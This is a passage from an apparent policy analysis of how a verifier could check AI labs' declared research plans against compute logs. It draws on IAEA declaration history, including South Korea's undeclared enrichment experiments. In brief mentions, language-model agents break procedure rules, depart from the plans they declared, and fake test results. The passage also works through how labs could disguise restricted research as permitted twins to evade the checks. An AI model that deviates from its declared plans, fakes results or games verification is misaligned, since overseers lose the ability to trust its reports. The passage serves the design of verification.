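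The notice a lab gives could depend on the change. The lab would not have to file anything to adjust a training setting within a declared range. It could file an amendment and carry on immediately if it added a test or replaced a dataset with another of the same kind. It would have to wait for the verifier's answer before using a critical resource, raising the chip ceiling or changing the research question. Rules like these should keep amendments well below the 2,000 a year that forty fast-changing projects might otherwise produce, though nobody knows how far below.

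The lab's own software could catch most forgotten amendments. Elkoussy and Perez tested a similar check on seven language models, using made-up tasks with simple arithmetic tools. When a model was about to break a rule of the procedure, the software blocked the action and issued a warning, but allowed the action if the model tried it again. Five of the seven models followed the procedure better with these warnings. A harsher version, which ended the run after repeated violations, gave the worst results for four of the seven because they had no chance to recover. A job scheduler could similarly hold an undeclared job until a researcher cancels it or files it as an amendment.

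A lab could also move a project far from its original plan through small, properly filed amendments. In the example, before the fourth step, the lab might file an amendment replacing the test for faked results with programming benchmarks. Fitness would then be 1 against the amended plan and 0.83 against the original. The verifier should calculate both and look more closely at projects where the gap keeps growing.

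### From a query to an inspection

A mismatch between a declaration and the logs doesn't show why the two differ. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a dilemma for checks on computing hardware. If an operator can dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction, the checks deter nobody, but if the verifier treats every bug as a violation, false alarms will soon destroy the agreement. Both parties therefore need to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive steps that ends in a finding of either technical error or malice. The overview, which is a draft, doesn't work out those steps. Checks on research have at least one more possible finding, that someone changed the plan and forgot to file an amendment.

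The draft distinguishes between kinds of failed check. An operator who can't produce the data behind a recorded fingerprint has failed. If the verifier's side reruns a computation and gets a different result, this leads to an investigation, because the operator may have described the job falsely or the equipment may be at fault. A research verifier could similarly distinguish between a missing log, which the lab was obliged to keep, and a log that doesn't fit the plan.

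Inspectors would first send the lab a written query about the skipped test, with a deadline for replying. The lab might answer that it ran the test on another cluster, or that the researcher responsible had left and the team moved the test to a later project. A good answer would cite a record made before the query arrived, such as a job on the other cluster or a dated message. If the lab has no such record, inspectors could visit, interview the team and run the test for faked results themselves on the archived model. The visit would take little effort, because the plan required the lab to keep both the new model and the copy from before training.

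A low score shouldn't be the only trigger for follow-up. If a critical resource appears in the log without an amendment, the verifier could skip the letter and go straight to an inspection, even if everything else matches. Small discrepancies could wait for a monthly batch. Scher argues that once plans are on file, a violation must come either from the authorities misclassifying a plan or from somebody evading registration, which would be flagrant. That seems too simple for research in which plans change every week, but it would hold better for critical resources, which are few and easy to recognise.

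### Keeping declarations confidential

States worry about revealing military sites, much as labs would worry about revealing unpublished ideas. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes a way for a state to declare all its sites and assets at the outset, in a form that commits it to the contents, and then reveal the sensitive parts one at a time. As diplomacy proceeds, inspectors can check step by step whether the original declaration was correct and complete. The paper applies the idea to the possible denuclearisation of North Korea.

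For each field of a declaration, a lab could combine the text with a long random number, compute a short fingerprint of the result and file only the fingerprint. The random number stops anyone from finding the text by trying likely guesses. When the verifier needs to see the field, the lab hands over the text and the number, and the verifier recomputes the fingerprint to check that the text hasn't changed.

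But a verifier can't check a sealed plan for restricted research. The lab would have to leave some fields unsealed, perhaps the chip ceiling, the end date and the answers about critical resources. Those fields might be enough to screen a project that is far from restricted research. For projects closer to it, software rather than the verifier's staff could read the whole declaration on a sealed machine at the lab. Scher suggests that an automated reviewer of code and experiment logs could release only findings that bear on compliance, such as the presence of a new training algorithm in some code. The same machine could match the plan to the logs and release the list of unmatched steps. Even that list might reveal sensitive information, so the two sides would have to agree on how much detail it contains.

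The logs also need protection. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention two ways to provide it. The lab could keep its logs on site and open them only after an incident, like an aircraft's flight recorder. Alternatively, regulators could receive the logs after a set delay, when the ideas in them are less valuable. AI research moves so fast that a six-month delay would protect a lab quite well, but for the same reason the verifier would discover a violation too late to do much about it.

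### Declarations a chip could check

The closest thing to a machine-readable declaration in the published proposals is what Petrie and Aarne call a compute graph declaration, which works at a much lower level than a research plan. The developer declares the basic operations in a job, such as matrix multiplications and transfers of data between machines, and the order in which each block of data arises from earlier ones. This is one of several uses they describe for secure hardware that would sit beside or inside AI chips, with a processor that monitors what the chip does and an enclosure that shows or resists tampering.

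The declaration can be static or dynamic. A static declaration describes the entire computation before it starts, so the hardware can check it against the rules in advance and then confirm that the chip follows it. With a dynamic declaration, the developer declares each operation as the chip performs it, and the hardware periodically checks the accumulated record. In both cases, the monitoring processor could recompute a random portion of the results to check whether the chip did what the developer declared.

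Static declarations suit jobs whose course doesn't depend on the data, such as running a simple network for a fixed number of steps. Many large models are unsuitable because they send each piece of text to different internal components, and nobody can list the route beforehand. A general mathematical limit also restricts what anyone can prove about a program's behaviour by reading it, though Petrie and Aarne are unsure how much this matters for AI workloads. Dynamic declarations avoid both problems but produce a lot of data. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate 10 kilobytes per second for each chip, so a job on 100,000 chips would generate a gigabyte every second. A job on eight chips would generate about 70 gigabytes in ten days, which would fit on a memory stick.

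A compute graph could solve much of the labelling problem, though it would not tell the two labs apart. If the line "fine-tune" in the research plan pointed to a static graph, and the hardware confirmed that the chips had executed that graph, the verifier would not have to trust the lab to say which job was the fine-tuning. The hardware is still a proposal, and in 2025 its designers hoped it would be ready for large-scale use by 2027.

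A dynamic declaration is a very trustworthy log. It contains no forecast, so a lab can't depart from it. Whether a declaration contains a forecast matters for research whose course nobody can predict.

### Research that nobody can plan

Researchers may reasonably object that they can't list six steps in advance when the second depends on the result of the first. AI agents often depart from their plans too. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three language models write a plan for each task and then carry it out. On a set of real software bugs, the agents completed their declared steps in order in only 12 to 25 per cent of runs, depending on the model. Agents completed longer plans less often. For one model, the share fell from 22 per cent for plans of four or five steps to 4 per cent for plans of more than ten. The test didn't penalise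 extra steps between the declared ones, but a verifier looking for undeclared work could not ignore them.

Software that forced agents to follow the structure of their plans raised the success rate on those bugs from 36 to 44 per cent, so enforcement need not make agents less useful. But fixing a known bug is much more predictable than research. The best kind of plan also varied between tasks, so a verifier would be unwise to insist on a single format. Oota and colleagues found that trying several rival plans worked best in simulated physical environments, while dividing the task into subgoals worked best for the bugs.

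One answer is to declare the work in stages. At the start, the lab states its overall question, limit on chips, critical resources and end date, but gives detailed steps only for the first stage. For the repair, the first stage might be two days of measuring how often the model fakes results on 500 problems. Once the lab has the figures, it declares the next stage.

Within a stage, the lab could also declare rules instead of a sequence, and then do the work in any order it liked. Rehse and colleagues describe several types of rules that conformance checkers already use. A lab might promise to train no more than five models, to test every trained model for faked results, and to use either the old dataset or the new one but not both. Some of these rules can't be judged broken while the work continues, because a lab that hasn't yet tested a model may still do so. Elkoussy and Perez check such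 rules only after the run is over, so a research project would need a firm end date to be checked the same way.

Dividing a project into stages adds delay and paperwork. If the lab divides a ten-day project into five stages and the verifier takes a day to review each stage after the first, the project takes fourteen days. If the lab declared a new stage for each of forty projects every two weeks, it would file about a thousand declarations a year. Automated review could remove most of the delay, but people would still have to write the declarations unless AI agents did.

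Declaring work in stages also weakens the evidence. A lab that declares its work the night before will nearly always do what it declared, so fitness will be close to 1 and provide very little evidence. The shorter the stages, the closer the declaration comes to being a log. A lab could also approach a restricted result through a dozen stages that each look harmless. The limits set at the start give some protection against this, and the verifier could reread the whole series whenever the lab files a new stage. The verifier could also require short, reviewed stages only for projects close to restricted work, and let the others declare a month or two at a time.

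## What a match or a mismatch shows about purpose

A fitness score measures how closely a log follows a plan, not the probability that a lab was hiding something. The lab that declared a repair, skipped the test for faked results and ran programming benchmarks may have wanted a model that was better at programming all along. Or its staff may have run short of time and used the tests they already had. The verifier's conclusion should depend on how often each kind of lab would produce such a log.

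The rule for this is elementary probability, and O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, applies it to arms control. Call a project disguised if the lab is doing restricted research under a declaration of permitted research, and honest otherwise. Then:

odds of disguise after the evidence = odds before × (chance of this evidence from a disguised project ÷ chance of it from an honest one)

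The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 10 makes the odds of disguise ten times higher, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

### When a declaration adds evidence

Some prohibited projects leave different traces from permitted ones, whatever the lab declares. If an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a log of a larger run shows a violation even if the lab declared it as research on medical diagnosis. The verifier doesn't need the declaration to establish this, though it might save some searching.

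Other prohibited projects leave exactly the same traces as permitted ones. The two labs that carry out the same repair for different reasons are an example, if the agreement prohibits work aimed at better programming. The likelihood ratio is 1 with or without the declaration, so the purpose cannot be determined from the logs.

A declaration adds evidence only where the records look ordinary on their own but odd compared with the plan. Many permitted projects run programming benchmarks, if only to check that a change hasn't damaged the model. Suppose, with made-up figures, that 40 per cent of honest projects and 80 per cent of disguised ones run them. The log alone then gives a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of disguise. Suppose also that, among projects that declared a test for faked results and no programming benchmarks, 60 per cent of the disguised ones and 4 per cent of the honest ones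 run the benchmarks anyway and skip the test. The same log now gives a ratio of 15. The ratio rises because the verifier knows from the plan what an honest lab would do next, and a lab with another aim has less reason to do it.

Which of these situations a project falls into depends partly on the records the verifier keeps. If the verifier tracks the repaired model for another month, it may find one lab using it to serve customers and the other using it to train a successor. If both labs had declared that they would not reuse the model in training, the second lab's reuse conflicts with its declaration. Even when a lab leaves no such trace, declarations limit it to as much restricted research as fits inside a permitted project. This limit is a benefit of declarations, but it isn't evidence about the lab.

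What an alarm shows also depends on what the check detects. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) explains that, for chips, an alarm from a detector built on declared work means "undeclared" and an alarm from a classifier means "training", but neither means "prohibited".

### How many flagged projects would be disguised

Suppose labs declare 1,000 projects, 5 of which are disguised, and the check flags 80 per cent of the disguised ones. It also flags 30 per cent of the honest projects, because researchers change their plans and forget to say so. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them for AI research.

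The check flags 4 of the 5 disguised projects and about 299 honest ones, so only 1.3 per cent of flagged projects are disguised, compared with 0.5 per cent of all projects. Even if the check caught all five, the 1.3 per cent would rise only to 1.6 per cent.

Flagging fewer honest projects helps far more. If labs file amendments promptly and the share of honest projects flagged falls to 3 per cent, about 30 honest projects are still flagged, and disguised projects rise to 12 per cent of all those flagged. This assumes that amendments reduce flags only on honest projects, but a lab with a disguised project can file them too. If prompt amendments also cut the share of disguised projects flagged to 20 per cent, most of the improvement disappears.

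| Illustrative assumption | Disguised projects flagged (of 5) | Honest projects flagged (of 995) | Disguised share of flagged projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few amendments | 4 | 299 | 1.3% |
| Prompt amendments by honest labs only | 4 | 30 | 12% |
| Prompt amendments by everyone | 1 | 30 | 3% |

Even a 12 per cent chance that a flagged project is disguised is far too low to justify an accusation, but it is a reasonable basis for a written query. Suppose the query clears 90 per cent of the flagged honest projects and 25 per cent of the disguised ones. That leaves three of each, so an inspection has an even chance of visiting a disguised project. Telling the two apart then depends mostly on the follow-up, and a verifier with good software but nobody to write the queries would struggle to do it.

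O'Neill complains that officials often describe a verification system by its detection rate alone. By his account, American intelligence agencies in 1979 rated a system "high confidence" if it would detect a violation at least 90 per cent of the time. A system that always raised the alarm would detect 100 per cent of violations, so the quality of a check depends on how its detection rate compares with its false alarm rate. A check that flags honest and disguised projects equally often is worthless at any detection rate, and every check will do this if the two kinds of project leave the same traces.

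The starting odds matter just as much, and inspectors may not agree on them. A check that flags 80 per cent of disguised projects and 3 per cent of honest ones has a likelihood ratio of about 27. An auditor who thought beforehand that 0.5 per cent of a rival country's projects were disguised would give a flagged project a 12 per cent chance of being disguised. A colleague who started at 20 per cent would give it an 87 per cent chance. Both would be reasoning correctly, as O'Neill points out, and rereading the log would not settle their disagreement. This could be awkward under the draft treaty, where American and Chinese officials would have to agree.

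The starting odds also depend on the check, because labs know about it. In an example from O'Neill, a weaker test gives a guilty reading for 30 per cent of violators and 20 per cent of the innocent, and a stronger one for 76 and 10 per cent. When each side chooses its best strategy, the stronger test cuts the chance of cheating from 53 to 12 per cent. Yet a guilty reading from the stronger test means a 50 per cent probability of a violation, compared with 63 per cent for the weaker test, because cheating is rarer. If nearly all the cases an AI verifier flagged turned out to be innocent, those cases alone wouldn't show whether it was failing or deterring violations very well.

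### Examining a sample of jobs

A verifier may not have time to examine every job closely. If a project has N jobs, k of them are inconsistent with its declaration, and the verifier examines n at random, the chance of finding at least one inconsistent job is:

P = 1 − (1 − n/N) × (1 − n/(N − 1)) × … × (1 − n/(N − k + 1))

The formula has one bracket for each inconsistent job. If 10 of 1,000 jobs are inconsistent and the sample contains 200 jobs, P is about 0.89. Each inconsistent job has roughly an 80 per cent chance of being left out of the sample, but the chance that all ten are left out is only about 11 per cent.

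Sampling is much less likely to find a single inconsistent job. If there is only one among the 1,000, the same 200 examinations have a 20 per cent chance of finding it. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, describe a similar problem at a store of spent reactor fuel. Each sealed cask holds 19 fuel elements, and each element contains about a bomb's worth of plutonium, so even one broken seal is serious. To have a five-in-six chance of finding one broken seal among 100, inspectors must check 84, which takes about seven hours. If one training job can contain an entire prohibited advance, sampling enough jobs to find it won't take much less work than reading them all.

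The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every inconsistent job they examine. If they recognise only half, the result falls from 0.89 to about 0.65.

Honest projects also have inconsistent jobs. Suppose a disguised project has ten among its 1,000 jobs and an honest but careless project of the same size has three. Examining 200 jobs would turn up at least one inconsistent job in 89 per cent of such disguised projects and 49 per cent of the careless ones, a likelihood ratio of only 1.8. If the verifier examines all 1,000 jobs and flags any project with an inconsistent one, it flags both projects and the ratio falls to 1. A verifier that examines more jobs therefore has to be more selective about which inconsistencies it counts, and the short list of critical resources seems the natural place to start.

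Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, warned that the inspected side may tamper with the population from which inspectors draw their sample. A lab has some control over both numbers in the formula, because the 1,000 excludes jobs it never logged and the ten excludes jobs its declaration allows.

### A lab that writes its declaration with the check in mind

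A lab planning restricted research would write its declaration with the verifier in mind, which the arithmetic so far does not account for. It might write a plan so broad that almost any log would fit, so a verifier would want to measure how precise a declaration is as well as how well it fits the log. Or it might declare a permitted project that leaves the same traces as the restricted one.

Either choice makes a match less reassuring. In the earlier example, 5 projects in 1,000 are disguised and only honest labs make prompt amendments. If 3 of those 5 have a permitted twin that the lab can declare, the check flags those 3 at the same 3 per cent rate as honest projects and still flags the other 2 at 80 per cent. Its overall detection rate falls from 80 to 34 per cent, and the disguised share of flagged projects falls from 12 to about 5 per cent.

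The effect on a clean result is more striking. If no lab had a twin to declare, only 0.1 per cent of unflagged projects would be disguised, a fifth of the original 0.5 per cent. With three twins, the figure is 0.34 per cent, so passing the check would be rather weak evidence that a lab was not disguising a project. The projects the check still caught would mostly be ones the lab had planned badly or ones that resemble no permitted project.

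The verifier can also choose conditions that barely restrict an honest lab but greatly restrict one that is hiding its purpose. A lab that only wants its model to stop faking test results can promise not to use the repaired model to train another. If the lab actually wanted a model that programs better so that it could help build the next model, that promise would defeat most of its purpose. Such a condition doesn't reveal the lab's purpose, but it makes the declaration less useful as cover, and breaking it may leave a trace. It is still unclear how many kinds of restricted research have a condition like this.

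### Penalties and audit rates

Whether a lab tries any of this depends on what it expects to gain and lose. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as a mathematical model of an inspector checking whether someone keeps an obligation they may have an interest in breaking. The aim is to find an inspection scheme that ideally makes them keep it.

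Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, set out the simplest version. Put in terms of AI research, a lab gains g from a violation and pays a penalty p if an audit catches it. An audit costs the verifier k and brings a reward r if it finds a violation. Neither side can afford to be predictable. A lab that always complied would make audits pointless, and once the audits stopped it would do better to violate. The only stable outcome is a mixture in which each side leaves the other indifferent:

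- The verifier audits with probability g/p, which makes the lab's expected gain from violating exactly zero.
- The lab violates with probability k/r, which makes the verifier's expected gain from auditing exactly zero.

If g = 2, p = 10, k = 1 and r = 20, the verifier audits 20 per cent of the time and the lab violates 5 per cent of the time. Doubling the penalty cuts audits to 10 per cent, but the lab still violates 5 per cent of the time, because the violation rate is k/r, which doesn't include the penalty. Halving the cost of an audit halves the violations. If this model were right, automated code review would prevent more violations than longer prison sentences.

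Tsebelis (1990) concluded that, under a wide range of conditions, harsher penalties for crime have no effect on offending at equilibrium. Weissing and Ostrom (1991) replied that this holds only in some cases. People's behaviour in laboratory experiments seems to fall somewhere in between. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) reviews these experiments and reports that higher punishment reduces inspection, but that offenders also respond to it more than the equilibrium predicts. Ishikawa and Fontanari recover the deterrent effect in simulations of finite populations whose members copy more successful neighbours. In their model, high penalties can eliminate crime, except where inspectors are extremely rare. This result is probably of limited relevance here, because a handful of AI labs facing one verifier isn't much like a population of imitators.

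A better reason to doubt the paradox is that a treaty verifier can publicly commit to an audit rate. Suppose the verifier in the example announces that it will audit 21 per cent of projects, chosen by a lottery that the labs can check. A violation then has an expected value of 2 − 0.21 × 10 = −0.1 for the lab, so the lab does better to comply. Doubling the penalty still matters, because the verifier can then announce a rate just above 10 per cent and get the same compliance with about half as many audits. Game theorists call this kind of commitment inspector leadership. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows that it also works over many periods, as long as the inspector still has inspections left.

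That last condition matters. Suppose an inspector can make one visit in twelve months and the penalty for a violation equals the gain from it. The inspector's best plan is to visit in the first month with probability 1/13, in the second with probability 1/12 if the visit is still unused, and so on, up to certainty in the last month. The lab complies until the visit happens. If the visit comes in March, the lab can violate freely from April. The draft treaty's limit of twenty inspections of suspected sites a year could create the same problem, since a state can keep count and know when none are left.

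These models mostly assume that an audit gets the right answer. Suppose instead that the verifier penalises every project its audit flags, that it flags disguised projects at rate d and honest ones at rate f, and that an honest project would otherwise gain nothing. An honest lab then also expects to pay something, and complying is better only if:

audit rate × (d − f) × penalty > gain

With the same gain and penalty as before, the verifier must audit more than 20 per cent of projects if audits are perfect. When d = 0.8, that minimum rises to 26 per cent at f = 0.03 and 40 per cent at f = 0.3. If honest and disguised projects leave the same traces, d equals f, the left side is zero, and no penalty deters anyone. This is a rough extension of the simple game. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) designs audit policies for people who try to game them, but leaves noisy and partial verification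 as an open problem, and a research verifier would face both.

The gains and penalties are guesses as well. According to *Timely inspection and deterrence*, inspections deter when the expected gain from illegal behaviour is "smaller than that for behaving legally", but someone has to estimate that gain. Avenhaus and Krieger consider a nuclear store with one surprise inspection a year and a full count at the end of the year. If inspections never miss a violation, the sanction has to exceed about 1.8 times what the operator gains from each quarter of undetected violation. This assumes the year-end count finds every violation. There is no such count for what a lab has learned, so the sanction for research would presumably have to be larger.

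A state that believed superintelligence would decide its future might value the gain from cheating so highly that no available penalty would outweigh it. Avenhaus and Krieger recall a dispute at the IAEA over whether one detection probability could be used for states with different incentives. The American statistician Carl Bennett said of the administrators who wanted a single probability, "They are looking for a technical solution of a political problem."

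### Whether a filed plan removes deniability

Scher argues for registering plans in advance partly because it takes away excuses. If the authorities have reviewed every plan, a lab caught doing restricted research must either have had its plan wrongly approved or have evaded registration, which would be flagrant. Registration does remove one common excuse, that the lab had no idea the authorities would object, because the lab could easily have asked.

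But the two explanations don't cover every case. A researcher may register a permitted plan, follow up an interesting result with restricted research, and forget to amend the plan. That breaches the duty to register, but it is hardly flagrant. Or a lab may do exactly what it declared and get a result that even its own researchers didn't expect. It seems harsh to count that as the reviewer's error.

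Approval can even give a lab an excuse. If a disguised project passes review, the lab can produce the approved plan and a matching log, and blame the verifier for any mistake. Without registration, it would have had to defend the project on its merits. Declaring plans in advance may therefore make a lab's most carefully planned violations easier to deny.

Registration replaces an excuse about purpose with an excuse about paperwork, which is easier to check. A lab can believably say once that it forgot to file, but the excuse weakens with repetition. If honest teams forget in 3 per cent of projects, a lab with forty projects a year should expect one or two lapses, and six or more would happen by chance only about 0.1 per cent of the time. This calculation assumes that lapses are independent, but one badly run team or a broken filing system could account for all six. The verifier can investigate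 such causes, but it has no comparable way to learn what a researcher privately hoped to find.

### Making the false declaration the offence

An agreement could make a false or missing declaration an offence in itself. The verifier would then have to prove only the discrepancy, not the reason for it. Nuclear cases in South Korea and Iran were also largely about what each state had failed to report.

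The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Scher cites as a model for a related mechanism, makes the chief executives and finance chiefs of American companies certify their financial reports every quarter, with criminal penalties for false statements. Scher suggests that AI organisations could periodically submit statements from perhaps five or more employees in different divisions, each asserting that no restricted research is active or planned. This would be cheap, but Scher expects it to be ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

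Project declarations could make such signatures more useful because they concern particular facts. An engineer asked to sign that nothing restricted is going on may not know whether that is true, but probably does know whether the team ran the test for faked results. A potential whistleblower can also contradict a specific declaration without having to interpret the company's motives.

A lab can also attest to dates. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers researchers a template in which they confirm that they haven't started collecting data. AI experiments are so easy to rerun that researchers may be tempted to register a plan after seeing the results. The attestation doesn't guarantee that they comply, but it makes a violation more damaging to their reputations. A verifier who held the logs could also prove the attestation false by finding a job from the experiment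 that ran before it was made.

Treating every unexplained discrepancy as an offence would mainly punish careless labs. In the example where only honest labs made prompt amendments, the check flagged 30 honest projects and 4 disguised ones. If none of these labs had an explanation, about 88 per cent of the punished projects would be honest. The fifth disguised project would escape punishment, as would any others whose labs had declared a permitted twin, because everything the verifier could check in their declarations would be accurate.

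An agreement could protect careless labs by punishing only those that knew their declarations were false. The verifier would then again have to prove a state of mind, though a narrower one. Emails and witnesses can often show whether a manager knew that the team had cancelled a test, but they may not show what the manager wanted the model for.

It could instead make the penalty depend on the discrepancy, with a small fine for a late amendment and a severe penalty for using an undeclared critical resource. This is probably more workable, but the small fines may not deter violations. In the earlier example, a violation was worth 2 to the lab. If the fine for a late amendment is 1, the lab still gains from the violation, even if the verifier audits every project and catches every discrepancy. Deterrence would depend almost entirely on the severe penalties, so the list of critical resources would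 need to include whatever is essential to a disguised project.

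## What happened when states had to declare research

Nobody has measured how often AI labs would file false declarations, but states have been declaring nuclear and chemical research to inspectors since the late 1990s, and some left things out. States usually had to give a purpose for the work, but inspectors mostly checked things such as amounts of material, numbers of machines and where people worked.

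### Nuclear research without nuclear material

Until 1997 a state could develop a centrifuge for enriching uranium without telling the IAEA, as long as it put no uranium in the machine. Ordinary safeguards track nuclear material, and engineers can develop a centrifuge to an advanced stage without using any. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret nuclear weapons programme. *Iran and the Evolution of Safeguards* (Hibbs, 2015) explains that the agency responded by seeking information about each state's entire fuel cycle, from uranium mining to waste storage.

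The result was the Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its existing safeguards agreement. The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1997) requires a state to describe its nuclear fuel cycle research in general terms and give its location, even if the research uses no nuclear material. The state must also submit its general plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years, including planned research, once its authorities have approved them.

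The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) set out what each entry should contain. A state gives the project's title and number, the state's connection with the project, a brief description of the work, the objectives and how far the researchers have met them. It adds the intended use of the results if the objectives don't make that obvious. An AI lab's declaration would need most of the same fields but far more detail than the single paragraph the IAEA accepts.

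The guidelines include sample declarations from an imaginary country, Ruritania. In one project, a government laboratory studies whether a laser method for separating stable isotopes could be adapted to enrich uranium. Ruritania declares the work in stages, with laboratory tests added to its ten-year plan for 2003 to 2006, "depending on the results" of the study. In its next yearly update, Ruritania reports that it has extended part of the study by a year to look at more lasers.

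States have until 15 May to submit that update, which covers the previous calendar year, so a project that began in January 2025 could stay undeclared until May 2026. Most of these filings therefore describe work already under way, and only the ten-year plans have to cover future work.

The protocol covers research "specifically related to any process or system development aspect" of seven activities, including enrichment, reactors and reprocessing. It leaves out "theoretical or basic scientific research", as well as work on medical and agricultural uses, health and environmental effects, and better maintenance. The guidelines define basic research partly by motive, as work that adds to knowledge without an application in view. They then offer two questions that are easier to answer:

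- Would the research, if it succeeded, have a direct application?
- Would that application relate directly to developing one of the seven activities?

A state should declare a project only if the answer to both questions is yes. For example, it should declare a chemist's measurements of reaction rates for a new reprocessing method. It doesn't have to declare similar chemistry used to recover a medical isotope from irradiated material, because the answer to the second question is no.

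These two chemists, like the two labs with identical fine-tuning runs, differ mainly in what they will do with the results. The state answers the questions itself, and if it answers no, inspectors have no declaration to compare with other evidence. An AI agreement that exempted research on medical diagnosis would have the same weakness. It might be safer to make labs declare exempt projects too, at least by title and computing budget.

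*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) describes a long argument among governments over private research. The protocol's first draft covered all fuel-cycle research known to the state. Germany objected that many separate companies and scientific bodies planned and paid for such work, mostly without having to register it. Japan said that governments could not guarantee that what companies told them was correct. Egypt and Slovakia wanted to drop the reporting of research that did not involve nuclear material.

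In the final text, a state must declare research that it funds, controls or specifically authorises. For purely private research, it need only make "every reasonable effort" to report, and only on enrichment, reprocessing and some kinds of waste processing. The negotiators understood this as a serious obligation, but it is weaker than a duty to declare. Private companies do most frontier AI research, so an AI agreement with the same compromise would apply only the weaker obligation to much of the most important research.

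States that already had nuclear weapons could also agree to declare less. The UK Government agreed to declare only research that was done for or with states without nuclear weapons, or was otherwise relevant to those states. An AI agreement could hardly make a similar exception for the United States and China.

The protocol forbids the agency to verify declarations "mechanistically or systematically". Analysts instead look for inconsistencies between a state's research declaration and its other declarations, its trade in nuclear equipment, environmental samples and open sources such as scientific papers. If a country's physicists published work on separating uranium with lasers but the country had declared no such research, the agency could ask why.

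The state must have a chance to explain before the agency draws any conclusion. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, inspectors can ask to visit, usually with at least 24 hours' notice. At a declared research site they may look around, take samples, measure radiation and read relevant production and shipping records. The protocol's list of permitted activities does not mention laboratory notebooks or interviews about why the researchers chose the project.

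Purpose does matter in one part of the check. If a planned research project has no connection with the state's nuclear programme or its plans for developing that programme, the guidelines call for an explanation. A country with no reactors and no plans to build any would find it hard to explain research on reprocessing reactor fuel. An AI verifier could similarly ask whether a project makes sense for the lab that declared it. A lab might struggle to explain an expensive repair to a model it had already withdrawn, for example, but a lab with a plausible cover story would pass.

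By the end of 2024 the agency had concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 75 of the 137 states with both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in force. It was still evaluating 61 others for undeclared material and activities, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Because these conclusions cover whole countries and rest on much more than research declarations, we can learn little from them about how well the declarations work, and more from individual cases.

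### South Korea's undeclared experiments

South Korea signed its protocol in June 1999, and the protocol came into force on 19 February 2004. In December 2002 and April 2003, inspectors asked to visit a laser research centre at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute in Daejeon, and South Korea refused both times. It let them in during March 2004 but would not allow sampling until it had filed its first declaration. It maintained that its laser enrichment research used no nuclear material.

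With that first declaration, on 23 August 2004, South Korea admitted that this was untrue. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) reports that scientists at the institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in early 2000, producing about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium from 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium. The fissile isotope made up 10.2 per cent of the enriched uranium on average and 77 per cent at most, compared with about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. The government said it had discovered the experiments only in June 2004, and that only the institute's president had authorised them.

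South Korea's explanation was innocent and fairly plausible. It said the experiments were part of a wider project to separate stable isotopes of other metals. The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea’s Nuclear Mis-Adventures* says the original aim was to separate an isotope of gadolinium that absorbs neutrons. The project was still running in 2004. It was developing lasers that might also suit uranium enrichment, and it had reused some of the equipment from the uranium experiments. Inspectors could not have told the legitimate work from the undeclared work by looking at the lasers, and would have needed to find uranium.

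Inspectors did find traces of an older experiment. In November 1997 they took samples from shielded rooms beside a research reactor in Seoul and found two particles of irradiated uranium with plutonium. The technique was fairly new to the agency, which treated the result cautiously. When the agency raised the matter in December 1999, South Korea did not acknowledge having separated any plutonium. Results from further samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, and South Korea admitted the experiment on 31 March 2004.

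In 1981, South Korean scientists irradiated about 2.5 kilograms of depleted uranium for 82 days, which produced roughly 0.7 grams of plutonium. In April and May 1982, they dissolved the fuel and tried to separate the plutonium. South Korea's inventory for 31 May 1982 still listed the fuel as being in the reactor, and in 1983 the country reported it to the International Atomic Energy Agency as discarded and never irradiated. Officials said that by 2004 no operating records or technical reports of the separation remained.

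Open sources led the agency to a third experiment. In October 2004, in reply to an enquiry, South Korea described an attempt between 1979 and 1981 to enrich uranium chemically. Scientists were testing whether the method could produce reactor fuel enriched to 3 per cent, but they reached only 0.72 per cent.

Even the August declaration omitted some of South Korea's work turning uranium compounds into metal, and only inspections revealed the omission. South Korea eventually declared about 154 kilograms of natural uranium metal from the 1980s. Its records matched that figure, but the agency could not confirm the scale of production because South Korea had dismantled the laboratories in 1994.

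The agency's November 2004 report lists only failures to report material, waste, experiments and designs. It contains no finding about why anyone did the work. South Korea said the plutonium experiment was done purely to satisfy the scientists' curiosity. The agency was still asking what the results were and whether anybody had used them, which was a sensible way to test that explanation.

On 26 November the agency's governing board called the failures a serious concern, but noted that the quantities were not significant and that nothing indicated the experiments had continued (IAEA, 2004). It welcomed South Korea's corrective actions and made no finding of non-compliance. South Korea had to correct its accounts and answer questions, but the board imposed no penalty.

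The board also thought the case showed the protocol's usefulness. That seems right, although the duty to declare was not the only pressure on South Korea. It had already admitted the plutonium experiment after two sets of samples, and it knew that inspectors could sample the laser centre once it had filed its declaration, so it had good reason to confess first.

Iran behaved somewhat similarly between 2003 and 2006, when it applied the protocol voluntarily. According to Hibbs, the most startling discoveries came from Iran's admissions that it had deceived the agency, rather than from visits under the protocol. But by then intelligence agencies had exposed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, and inspectors were collecting samples and documents.

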